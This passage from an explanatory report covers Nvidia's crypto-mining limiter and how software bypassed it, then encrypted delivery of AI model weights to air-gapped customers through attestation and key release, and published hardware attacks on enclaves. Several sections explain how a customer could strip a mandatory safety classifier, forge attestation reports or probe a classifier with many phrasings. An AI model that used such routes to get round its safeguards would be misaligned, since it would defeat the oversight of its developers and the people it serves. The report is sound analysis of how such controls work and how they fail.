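Nvidia had commercial reasons too. When coin prices collapse, miners sell their used cards to gamers, and Smith and Cutress write that this had badly hurt Nvidia after the previous boom. Gamers have little use for a card without a display output, so it cannot compete with Nvidia's new cards. An order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the same thinking during that earlier boom, when senior managers wanted to sell to miners while protecting the gaming business from their demand.

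Nvidia did not apply the limit to cards it had already sold. Smith and Cutress suggest this was because owners could have kept their old drivers, which had no limit.

### The handshake

Nvidia first claimed that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter". PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* quotes a later, more careful version, in which a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware (the software stored on the card itself) prevents users from removing the limit. A spokesperson had said much the same on Twitter on 19 February, writing "It's not just a driver thing" in a post that Tom's Hardware reproduced.

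Nvidia published little about how the handshake worked. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, says it checked digital signatures on the driver and the firmware, as a console checks a game's, so the card would reject a driver if an owner had removed the limit from it.

Smith and Cutress doubted the limit from the start. They called it "driver-based DRM" and pointed out that miners needed to defeat only one driver to remove the limit from every RTX 3060.

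### From launch to full speed

| Date | Event | Ethereum mining speed, compared with an unlimited card |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale at $329 | About 50% |
| Mid-March 2021 | Nvidia releases a driver without the full limit | Up to 100% in some set-ups |
| Mid-May 2021 | New RTX 3060s start to require a newer driver | About 50% on the new cards |
| Late May 2021 | Newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards also have the limit | About 50% |
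| 15 August 2021 | Outside software restores part of the speed | 68–70% |
| 7 May 2022 | Outside software restores the rest | 100% on all but two models |
| Later in May 2022 | The same company's software reaches the other two | 90% on those two |
| 15 September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining | No mining left to limit |

Nvidia itself released the March driver to software developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme. The driver raised the RTX 3060's speed from about 25 million guesses per second to between 45 and 50 million, according to Notebookcheck. Nvidia said that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but people already had copies. The card accepted the driver because Nvidia's signature on it was genuine, and the driver had no expiry date, so miners could go on using it indefinitely. The driver was for Windows,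 which limited the damage because large mining operations mostly used Linux, as Smith notes.

The fix applied only to new cards, so cards from the first batches could keep using the March driver. In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, Smith (2021) reports that RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May would not work with drivers older than one Nvidia released on 29 April. Smith guesses that Nvidia had blown a fuse inside the chip, as Microsoft did in the Xbox 360 to block old system software.

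Nvidia then extended the limit to three more models, which would have "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, on the box, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. This version lasted longer, but in August 2021 a mining program called NBMiner recovered some of the lost speed, as TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reports. The following May, the mining software company NiceHash tweeted that it had restored full speed, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). The hardware site Benchmark.pl confirmed the result, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). The unlock excluded two newer models with a revised limiter, but Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock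 for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that NiceHash had almost fully unlocked those within weeks.

The extended limit held fully for under three months and partly for about eleven. To bypass it, an owner needed only a PC, the card and a downloaded program, because a software company had already done the difficult work for everyone.

Nvidia's narrowly worded promise, that users could not remove the limit from the driver, may have remained true, since TechPowerUp describes NBMiner as working around the restriction. A signature check can ensure that the genuine limiter is running, but not that it detects all the mining it should.

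### An approved mistake

In March 2021, Nvidia mistakenly signed a driver that let users get around the mining limit. They didn't need Nvidia's signing keys, whereas Sony lost control of the PlayStation 3 because hackers calculated its keys.

The same thing could happen to Alder, the developer in the hospital example. Suppose an engineer builds a test version of the inference server without the classifier, and someone adds its fingerprint, e41d, to the approved list by mistake. When the hospital starts that version, its processor accurately reports e41d and Alder's service releases the key, even though attestation has worked correctly. If the hospital has a network link, Alder can take e41d off the list the next morning and refuse the key at the next restart. Behind an air gap, the checker uses the list it already has until the customer brings in a new one, and a customer that prefers the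 test version may delay doing so.

As precautions, Alder could sign test versions with a separate key that customers' machines don't accept. It could also give each approved version an expiry date, which Nvidia's driver lacked, and enforce it with a tamper-proof clock.

### What the card could recognise

Nvidia cared about who bought its cards, but a driver can examine only the computation, which does not reveal whether the user is a gamer or a professional miner. The limit would halve the mining speed of someone who played games in the evening and mined overnight on the same card, but it would not stop a reseller from buying fifty cards to sell at double the price.

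The driver also checked for a few signs of the buyer's circumstances. Smith reports that one was whether the card was connected to a monitor, since mining machines often have none. This is only a rough clue, because a university may also run cards in a server room without monitors.

Even the pattern that the limit detected did not exactly match the mining Nvidia wanted to slow. In early March 2021, miners were reported to have defeated the RTX 3060's limit, but Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, explains that some of them were mining Ravencoin, a currency the limit did not cover. The limit also slowed mining of Ethereum Classic, a much less valuable currency whose algorithm is nearly identical to Ethereum's. When Nvidia dropped the limit in October 2022, PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*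 (2022) reported that an RTX 3080 Ti tested on Ethereum Classic went from 75 million to 103 million guesses per second.

Billy Tallis, in a comment under Smith and Cutress's article, argued that Nvidia's main problem was working out when to apply the limit, rather than making it secure. He expected the company to end up maintaining something like an antivirus program, with a growing list of patterns. Another reader replied that a cryptocurrency adapts much more slowly than a virus, because changing its algorithm splits the currency in two.

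Nvidia also reduced the harm from detection errors by slowing the computation instead of blocking it. If the driver had misclassified a weather simulation as mining, the scientist would still have got the right answer, but later.

### Who bought the cards

The limit could have achieved its aim even if it could be broken, because it only had to discourage miners when they were deciding whether to buy. PC Gamer expected uncertainty about mining speed to discourage them at first, even if someone later defeated the limit.

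Many miners may have bought the cards anyway because even a limited card could make a profit. In March 2021, Smith estimated that an unlimited RTX 3060 made about $5 a day in profit. At the list price of $329, it would pay for itself in 66 days. If profit fell in line with speed, a card at half speed would need 132 days, and one at 70% would need 94. Few people could find a card at list price, but repaying the purchase in a few months would still appeal to someone who expected coin prices to hold. Notebookcheck, summarizing an investigation by PCMag, says that miners did buy limited cards during the shortage because the cards still made money and there was little else to buy.

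NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* reports that cards with the mining limit made up more than 80% of shipments of the then-current gaming generation in the quarter that ended in August 2021. By February 2022, nearly all desktop cards shipped from that generation had the limit, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*, which also states that the company had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand. Six months later, gaming revenue had fallen 33% in a year, and the chief financial officer still could not say how much of the fall came from miners, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA gaming revenue*.

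Sales of the dedicated mining cards offer a better clue. If the limit had pushed large numbers of miners away from gaming cards, many should have bought the dedicated ones instead. Revenue from the dedicated cards was $155 million in the first quarter of Nvidia's 2022 financial year, then $266 million, $105 million and $24 million in the next three. Nvidia had expected $400 million in the second quarter and blamed the shortfall on lower mining profits, according to StatementDog's transcript of its August 2021 earnings call. The year's total was $550 million, compared with $12.5 billion in gaming revenue. These weak sales do not prove that miners kept buying gaming cards, because miners also had reason to avoid cards they could not resell to gamers.

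Card prices seem to have followed the value of the coins. In *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, Wilson (2022) found that second-hand prices of the most efficient mining cards moved with Ethereum's daily returns. The Block notes that card prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, while the limit was still partly working. If the limit had been keeping many miners from buying cards, prices should have risen after NiceHash removed it in May. But in June, Fortune (2022) reported that miners might be selling spare cards because collapsing coin values had made mining less profitable. That collapse could have hidden any effect of removing the limit.

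Nvidia sold several models both with and without the limit in 2021, so comparing the buyers of the two versions would be a cleaner test of its effect. Without that comparison, the most plausible account is that the limit somewhat reduced what miners would pay in the summer of 2021, when it worked best, and that the price of Ethereum had a far larger effect.

### Mining compared with a language model

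Cryptocurrency mining, the use Nvidia chose to limit, is unusually easy to recognise. An RTX 3060 making 50 million guesses per second, with 64 memory reads per guess, repeats the same small operation about three billion times a second for as long as the owner mines. Very little other software behaves like that. Miners could not switch to a different calculation, because other computers on the network check every winning result. They could only try to hide the calculation from the limiter, which their software eventually managed to do.

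A chip's computations reveal much less about how a language model is being used. The server performs the same kinds of multiplication on the same weights whether a nurse asks about a dose or an analyst asks which residents attended a protest. A driver might be able to tell training a model from running one, a distinction that some proposals for limiting the workloads of AI chips would need, but telling those two requests apart requires reading their text. Unlike a miner, who must produce a result the cryptocurrency's network will accept, the analyst can also rephrase the request or split it into harmless-looking parts and still get a useful answer.

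Slowing the computation would not help much either. A miner's income depends on the number of guesses, so half the speed means roughly half the income, but someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent needs only one good answer and can wait an hour for it. Slowing would matter more to an agency that wants to score ten million personal files, although the agency could add servers if its licence let it run the model on them.

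Limits on content have an advantage over limits on purpose because they give a classifier something definite to look for. Instructions for a nerve agent have to contain certain chemistry however the user asks for them, and a classifier can recognise many phrasings of the same dangerous subject. A user can still disguise that chemistry, much as the mining programs got past Nvidia's limiter. But a summary of phone records contains nothing comparable to show whether it was made for a rescue or for surveillance.

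## Encrypted model weights on a customer's premises

Nvidia's mining limit was designed to detect what an owner was doing with a graphics card. The company's data-centre chips now support a different control, called confidential computing, which keeps the model out of the owner's reach regardless of how the chip is used. The developer delivers the weights encrypted, and they become readable only inside a hardware enclave that has passed attestation. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) documents the first version for Nvidia's graphics chips, and the newer Blackwell generation also supports it.

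Nvidia says the biggest risk for a company that supplies a model is that the owner of the infrastructure will steal the weights. It has published a reference architecture (a blueprint for engineers) for installing proprietary models on machines that customers run, and last updated it in June 2026.

### How the weights arrive

In the hospital example, Alder kept the decryption key at its own offices and checked the hospital's server over a network link. In Nvidia's blueprint, the key is kept on the customer's premises instead. Alder builds the complete software image for the enclave, from the operating system to the inference server. It also encrypts the weights and writes the rules for releasing the key. Alder then loads the key and the rules into a key service at the customer's site, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*.

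When the hospital starts the image, a verifier sends a fresh random number, and the central processor and the graphics chip both return signed evidence tied to that number. The verifier needs both because, according to Intel, the central processor's enclave establishes trust in the graphics chip and manages the data sent to it. The verifier compares the evidence with a list of approved values and rejects old reports, unexpected firmware and revoked certificates. If everything matches, the key service sends the key into the enclave and the model starts. The hospital's technicians can still switch the server on and off and monitor its speed.

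According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, this design prevents an administrator from reading the enclave's memory, taking readable weights off a disk, or attaching ordinary debugging tools. It does not cover physical attacks, side channels (leaks through side effects such as timing), flaws in the inference server, or a compromised administrator of the key service. The gap in physical protection matters most when the server is on the customer's premises, and only experiments can show how well the hardware resists such attacks.

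Very large models need several graphics chips. On Hopper, Nvidia lets an enclave contain either one chip or all eight in a server. Verma and Drean (2026) explain in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that Hopper leaves the traffic between graphics chips unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts it. In both generations the weights are unencrypted in the graphics chip's memory, because Nvidia assumes that nobody can read data inside the chip's package.

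### Whose secrets the enclave keeps

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between keeping the user's prompts and answers secret and keeping the developer's weights secret. A system can do either or both. Some of the best-known services protect the user's prompts and answers. Google Cloud uses enclaves to help run Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing its users' AI requests, and Cohere sells a version of its service that hides customers' data from whoever operates the machines.

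In those services, the customer wants proof that the operator cannot look inside, whereas a developer that protects weights on a customer's premises wants proof that the customer cannot. Both can use the same chips and signed reports, so a product's use of confidential computing does not show whether the developer can enforce any limits on the customer.

Nvidia's blueprint protects both the developer and the customer, which makes some usage limits harder to enforce because the developer sees neither the prompts nor the answers. Alder can be certain that its software is running at the hospital but know nothing about what the staff ask it. If Alder wants to limit what the model is used for, it is in the same position as Anthropic was with Claude Gov.

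The hospital also has reason to worry, because it is running a sealed program from an outside company on its patients' records. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all parties be able to read the program's source code and that the build be reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the same code gets exactly the same file. The hospital's engineers could then compile Alder's code, get the fingerprint 7c3e, and know that the enclave contains only that program. Nvidia says that the parties usually don't need full access to each other's code, but that high-assurance deployments may call for source review or reproducible builds. A military customer would probably insist on one or the other.

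### What customers can buy

Google put Gemini on general sale for air-gapped sites on 27 August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Gemini runs there on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud for the customer's own building. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* says the disconnected version is built to stay disconnected "in perpetuity". Dell, which makes servers for Gemini, says the model and the customer's data stay encrypted as they move from system memory to the graphics chips.

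In April 2026 the cloud company Cirrascale announced a smaller package that runs Gemini on a single Dell server, which the customer can own. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said the model exists only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If someone interferes with the enclave, he said, the server shuts down, stores a marker and must go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Cirrascale launched the product as a preview and expected general sales by July.

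VentureBeat adds that even someone who physically possesses the server cannot access the model. But Nvidia, which makes the server's graphics chips, excludes physical attacks from the threats it says its technology prevents. Driggers's account is also a seller's description of the product, not a test result.

Other developers can buy the components for such a system. Fortanix (2025) launched a platform with NVIDIA for use on customers' premises. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, controls the release of keys. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists two deployments that protect weights on premises, one by Dell and SpaceXAI and one by Fortanix and the speech-recognition company Deepgram. The components still need some assembly. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* warns that the standard packages of Ubuntu 24.04, a common server operating system, lack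 parts that a host machine needs for these enclaves.

These vendors advertise secrecy for the weights and for the customer's data. A developer that also wanted to make a classifier compulsory, or to enforce an end date offline, would have to build that on top of the vendor's product. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper sets out design principles and lists delivery to customers' premises as one possible use. It does not describe a way to buy Claude.

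### What the protection costs

An early test, Phala's *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024), found that most ordinary requests took less than 5% longer with confidential computing turned on. Later tests covered more situations, and some results were much worse. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) tested servers that swapped models in and out of the graphics chip. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* covers a Blackwell server running an inference program that engineers had adapted to the enclave. Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil sells confidential AI services, compared adapted and ordinary programs on the same kind of server.

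| Test | Workload | Effect of turning protection on |
|---|---|---|
| Phala | Most ordinary requests on Hopper | Less than 5% slower |
| *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* | Repeatedly swapping models | About 31–41% less output |
| Nvidia | Adapted program on Blackwell | 1–7.5% less output |
| Verma and Drean | Best adapted program on Blackwell | About 1% more time per word fragment |
| Verma and Drean | Ordinary program on Hopper and Blackwell | About 30% to over 100% more time per word fragment |
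| Verma and Drean | Training on Hopper and Blackwell | 18–32% less output |

Verma and Drean trace the slowdown to the links between chips. Arithmetic inside the graphics chip takes almost no extra time, but the central processor has to encrypt whatever it sends to the graphics chip and leave it in a shared staging area, where the graphics chip collects and decrypts it. On Blackwell, the normally fastest route for such transfers slowed from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11. Loading a terabyte of weights over one such link would take between a minute and a half and just over four minutes, instead of 18 seconds.

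Loading happens rarely, but the two processors also exchange small messages for every word fragment. An ordinary inference program stops to wait for each message, while an adapted one keeps running and leaves the waiting to a separate worker. An answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take about 10.8 seconds in Nvidia's slowest case and more than 20 in Verma and Drean's. The slowdown was worst when the server had few users, as might well be the case for a small customer.

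Customers who dislike the delay cannot turn the protection off and keep using the model. In the tests in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the model must not start if the graphics chip is outside its confidential mode.

### Copying and approved software

Encrypted delivery helps most directly against copying. The hospital can't use its copies of Alder's file without the key, but it can keep a copy for decades and open it if the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise against using one key for too many copies of a model. Separate keys give limited protection if every customer has the same weights, because one leaked key and its matching file are enough to expose the model.

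The enclave also enforces the limit on software. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* explains that if an operator changes any measured component, even to repair a broken server in an emergency, the key service stops releasing the key until someone reviews, approves and registers the new measurement.

The contract has to say who approves the measurements. In the main blueprint, the developer defines them. In another version, for the server-management system Kubernetes, Nvidia has the security software's supplier and the platform operator register the approved values. The platform operator may be the customer, in which case the customer would help maintain the list that is supposed to restrain it.

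Alder must also take a flawed version off the approved list as soon as its replacement is ready. Otherwise, if Alder finds a serious flaw in 7c3e in May and approves a corrected version, d512, the hospital could still start 7c3e, receive the key in the normal way, and use the flaw to get at the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. It resembles reinstalling old system software on a console.

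### Expiry

A developer with access to the key service can disable the key when a licence ends, and Nvidia's tests require the model to fail the next time it starts. But Nvidia says attestation is "typically a one-time startup event", so if the hospital's licence ends on 31 March and nobody restarts the server, the model could still be answering questions in June.

Alder can close this gap by having the inference server ask for new permission every morning and stop if it gets none. The hospital cannot remove that check without changing the measurement and losing the key. With readable weights the check would be worthless, because, as Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, point out, the user could find it in the code and delete it. (Some researchers are looking for ways to lock the weights mathematically instead.)

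Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when a model has to start. They propose this to prevent theft, but it would also let the developer allow or refuse every restart. If a hospital's server crashed at 3 a.m., the hospital would have to wait for someone at Alder to connect the key service before it could restart the model.

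A limit on the number of requests needs a counter that survives a restart, but some enclaves have no permanent storage of their own. Cirrascale offers to bill customers by the token, a word fragment that models read and write. On a disconnected server, this billing requires someone to trust the recorded token count.

### A classifier the customer cannot remove

Attestation can also make a classifier compulsory, as it did at the hospital, where the technician who removed the classifier lost the key.

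*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests a related idea, aimed at companies that offer the public an AI agent and falsely claim to run a safeguard on it. The system puts an open-source safeguard into an enclave on Amazon's cloud and measures it, then loads the company's private agent. For each answer, the enclave signs a document containing the safeguard's measurement and a fingerprint of the question and answer. The user can check the document offline.

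The researchers tested the check by altering a line of the safeguard's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100, and the answer shown to the user in another 100. The check detected every change.

Answers took 25% longer to generate in one experiment and 38% longer in the other, and the safeguards ran 28–30% slower. Signing added about a tenth of a second. The server cost about 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, mainly because the enclave has to hold all the safeguard's supporting software in memory. Jin and colleagues consider this acceptable for a chatbot.

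An air-gapped site could not copy the experiment unchanged, because the agent's model, GPT-5.1, ran on outside servers, as did Llama Guard, the classifier in one of the two experiments. The enclave contained the code that called them. The signed document proved that this code had run, but users had to decide for themselves whether to trust the outside services. At the hospital, the model and the classifier would both have to run inside the enclave, so the slowdown measured on Nvidia's chips is a better guide to what to expect there.

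Jin and colleagues warn against presenting such a proof as a proof of safety. In their test, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged as unsafe were harmless. The safeguard's code is also public, so a dishonest company can study it for ways to get around the safeguard.

A customer with its own server is better placed to do this than the companies Jin and colleagues had in mind. It can try thousands of phrasings against the classifier without Alder noticing. On a hosted service, a long run of blocked requests might lead the developer to close the account. Alder could have the enclave report how many requests it has blocked, but in Nvidia's blueprint the machine's operator decides whether to collect such reports. Alder might issue the next key only if it regularly receives the count.

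The study raises another difficulty for customers who want to connect the model to their own tools. The enclave does not measure an agent that the company loads later, so an agent that could run commands inside the enclave might bypass the safeguard. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text instructions from outside, which would rule out much of what makes agents useful.

### Holding the key across an air gap

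Without a network link, the key service has to run on the customer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that whoever runs the machine could decrypt the weights if anyone except the developer controls that service and only software rules protect the key. Under Nvidia's blueprint, the developer controls the rules for the key and the customer controls the infrastructure. Fortanix's hardware security module makes that division more credible because it protects the key in a tamper-resistant device. Alder would then have to trust both the server and the module in the hospital's building.

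The key service could instead run inside the model's own enclave, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read a RAND report on securing model weights as effectively requiring this at its two highest security levels, which are meant to protect against attackers such as state hacking groups. But if an enclave has no permanent storage, the key is lost when the enclave stops running, for example in a power cut. The hospital would then have an encrypted file that nobody could open until Alder supplied the model again.

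### Clocks and revocation

The random number in an attestation report shows that the report was made after it was requested, but it does not give the date. A key service that stops working on 31 March needs a clock, and in an air-gapped building the customer runs the machines that supply the time. Alder could use a clock inside the hardware security module if the hospital's administrators had no way to set it. Otherwise, Alder has to trust the customer not to set the clock back.

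Verifiers normally learn from Nvidia's online services that a chip's key is no longer trustworthy. Nvidia calls its cloud verification service the most secure option in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, software for air-gapped systems that stores a local copy of Nvidia's approved values and revocation data. Customers can get it only by agreement with Nvidia. Verifying locally does not remove the dependence on Nvidia, since Intel's local verifier still takes its approved values from Nvidia's service.

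A stored copy of the revocation data goes out of date. In Nvidia's tests, attestation has to fail if this data is missing or has expired, so a customer that stops bringing in new data will eventually be unable to restart the model. This gives the developer some control, but the expiry period is hard to choose. If the data is valid for 90 days and Nvidia revokes a chip's key on day 5, the hospital's verifier may keep accepting that chip for another 85 days, and a model that is already running may continue beyond that. If the data is valid for only a week, one late courier could leave the hospital without its model after a power cut. Checking the expiry date also depends on the clock.

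The customer has little reason to update the revocation data quickly when the revoked chip is its own. It cannot forge Nvidia's signature on the data, but it can leave the new copy unused.

### Updates across the gap

Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes a manual way to deliver software. Someone downloads it on a connected machine, carries it across on a portable drive, and compares its checksum, a short value computed from the file, with the published one. A matching checksum assures the customer that the file arrived intact, but it doesn't force the customer to install it.

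The hospital can therefore refuse to install an update, and Alder can refuse to approve software it did not build. The hospital has more power when Alder wants to tighten a classifier or withdraw a flawed version, because the new list of approved versions cannot take effect until the hospital carries it in. If Alder has a clock it can trust, it could reduce that power by putting expiry dates on approved versions. Nvidia's mining driver lacked this precaution.

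Cirrascale's method avoids some of these problems. Its customers can briefly connect the appliance to Google over a private line to load a new version of Gemini. For customers who never allow a connection, the company wipes the old server and replaces it with one that already contains the new model. If Cirrascale owns the hardware, it can also use the exchange to inspect the old machine for tampering and, when a contract ends, to take the model away. But this works only if the customer agrees to give the server back.

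## Attacks on hardware enclaves by the machine's owner

Encrypted delivery depends on a hardware enclave that can keep secrets from the customer, who has the server's administrator password and can open its case. Researchers have attacked enclaves using both kinds of access. Chip makers have usually fixed the flaws that an administrator could exploit through software alone. But in 2025 and 2026, researchers also broke the enclaves in current server processors with cheap devices that fit between the processor and its memory. Neither Intel nor AMD promised to fix the weaknesses behind the 2025 attacks.

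### What an administrator can do from the keyboard

Intel's SGX has the longest record of such attacks. In August 2018, two research teams disclosed Foreshadow, the attack that later exposed PowerDVD's disc keys. To save time, a modern processor may carry out an instruction before checking whether the program has permission, then discard the result if it does not. The discarded work still leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An administrator could use those traces to recover an enclave's secrets, including the key that signs attestation reports. Intel changed the microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside the processor, and gave repaired machines new attestation keys so that a checker could tell them from unrepaired ones.

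Other attacks followed almost every year. In Plundervolt (2019), software lowered the processor's voltage until an enclave made errors in its calculations. SGAxe (2020) recovered attestation keys from fully updated PCs, and Downfall (2023) read data that other programs had left in the processor. Intel responded with new microcode or settings, which sometimes slowed the processor.

AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects a whole virtual machine instead of a single program, has also had security flaws. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. It also lists HyperTheft (2024), which extracted the weights of AI models. In February 2025, Google disclosed a flaw that let an administrator load malicious microcode into AMD processors. AMD released a fix, and software inside the enclave can check the attestation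 report to confirm that the machine has it.

Alder, the developer in the hospital example, can therefore withhold the decryption key from an unrepaired server, but it cannot recover weights that someone has already copied.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that also undermines the check that a machine has been updated, for one generation of AMD server processors, code-named Milan. AMD derives each chip's attestation key from a secret seed and the chip's firmware version, so an updated chip gets a new key. The researchers extracted the seed using software alone. Anyone who has the seed can calculate the keys for later versions, so a machine that hasn't been updated can pass for one that has.

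XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on SEV-SNP. The machine passes its start-up checks without setting up some critical memory protections, so an attacker who controls the hypervisor can read and change an enclave's memory or forge valid attestation reports. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, November 2026) also covers Skyfall, which lets privileged software recover an enclave's data from inside the processor. According to *SKYFALL*, that attack exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier family of flaws.

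### Devices between the processor and the memory

A server's processor sends data to separate memory modules over wires on the motherboard, and it encrypts an enclave's data before sending it. In four recent attacks, researchers placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module. Some interposers only record the encrypted traffic, and others interfere with it.

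| Attack | Enclaves affected | Reported equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (October 2025) | Intel SGX, with older DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An attestation key that can sign any SGX report |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | Sensitive data from protected memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in an AMD enclave |
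| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 | Data from protected memory and forged TDX reports |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, attacked TDX, Intel's enclave for whole virtual machines. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had every update and full trusted status. They built their equipment from second-hand parts, and note that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. According to a report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel. A customer that runs its own server already has that control.

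The low prices do not include the cost of expertise. The $159 figure in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) excludes research and assembly. But the researchers have published their designs, so another team would not have to repeat all the research.

TEE.fail and WireTap exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. Writing the same value twice to the same address produces the same encrypted data, so someone who watches the traffic can learn to recognise it. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), SGX on consumer processors resisted this type of attack because its encryption varied with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this protection to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The change made room in enclaves for large language models, which would not fit into 512 megabytes, but it also exposed the enclaves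 to interposers.

DDRop exploits a different omission. The processor can decrypt data from memory but cannot tell whether it is the latest version. De Meulemeester and colleagues use a device that makes the memory keep old data when the processor tries to overwrite it. Installing the device takes minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

They then ran their own virtual machine with software of their choice and had TDX issue a valid report containing the fingerprint of a trusted program. This worked even in TDX's stronger protection mode. At the hospital, the server without a classifier, whose true measurement is b09a, could report the approved 7c3e without anyone extracting an attestation key.

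None of the four devices accesses the graphics chip's own memory, although the weights pass through the central processor on the way there. A customer who can forge a report doesn't need to intercept the weights, because the developer's service will send the key.

### How one leaked key affects other machines

An attestation report is convincing because only a genuine processor should have the key that signs it, but the signature does not show where the key is now. Suppose the hospital's technician extracts the key from a second-hand server of the approved type. When Alder sends the random number 58213, the technician can write a report containing 58213 and 7c3e on any computer, even one without an enclave, and sign it. The report passes all three of Alder's checks. It also contains the public key that Alder uses to encrypt the decryption key for the weights. The technician supplies a public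 key whose private key they hold, so they can recover the decryption key and read the weights outside any enclave.

Chuang and colleagues extended this to Nvidia's graphics chips without breaking the chips themselves. Because they could forge the central processor's reports, they could present a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own. This let them pass Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads without enclave protection.

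Secret Network, a blockchain system that relied on SGX, kept the same master key in the enclave of every validator (a computer that helps run the network). Chuang and colleagues obtained that key by attacking a single machine, which exposed the entire network's confidential data. A developer that uses one key for every customer's copy of a model takes the same risk.

Each processor has its own attestation key, so the chip maker can revoke one that leaks, but only after someone reports the leak. A customer that has extracted a key for private use has no reason to publish it, and according to KU Leuven, the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace.

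Alder can do better by keeping a list of individual processors and refusing all others. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects are adopting such lists, limited to processors in secure places. The technician's second-hand server and a key bought from a stranger would then be useless. The hospital could still attack the listed server, which is in its own basement.

A client can verify a legitimate server's attestation report and still send its data to a compromised server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that found this problem in a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented it.

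### A promise made to cloud tenants

Chip makers designed server enclaves mainly for tenants, the companies that rent computers from a cloud provider. Tenants want to keep their data from the provider's administrators and from any software those administrators control. The machines are in a guarded data centre, and the provider would lose business if its staff attached devices to them. Intel and AMD could therefore promise no protection against physical attacks and still offer tenants a useful product.

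*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) says the design assumes that whoever physically hosts the hardware will "refrain from invasive physical attacks against the silicon", which include placing devices on the memory wires. After the TEE.fail attack, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that, for the same reason, the company plans no mitigation. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that new microcode cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors.

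Companies sometimes respond to attacks they consider "out of scope." In 2024, researchers broke SEV-SNP with $10 of equipment in an attack called BadRAM, and AMD released new firmware and recommended memory modules with locked settings. Battering RAM, an attack by the same team, got around those fixes. AMD also fixed a firmware flaw in December 2025, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though exploiting the flaw required physical access. But that fix was AMD's choice, so a developer cannot count on AMD to fix the next flaw.

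The researchers dispute which attacks the vendors say their enclaves should withstand. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has the machines. They list who might gain access to a server: rogue technicians, someone who tampers with it in transit, and governments that compel a provider to open it. These dangers are real but fairly unusual for a cloud tenant.

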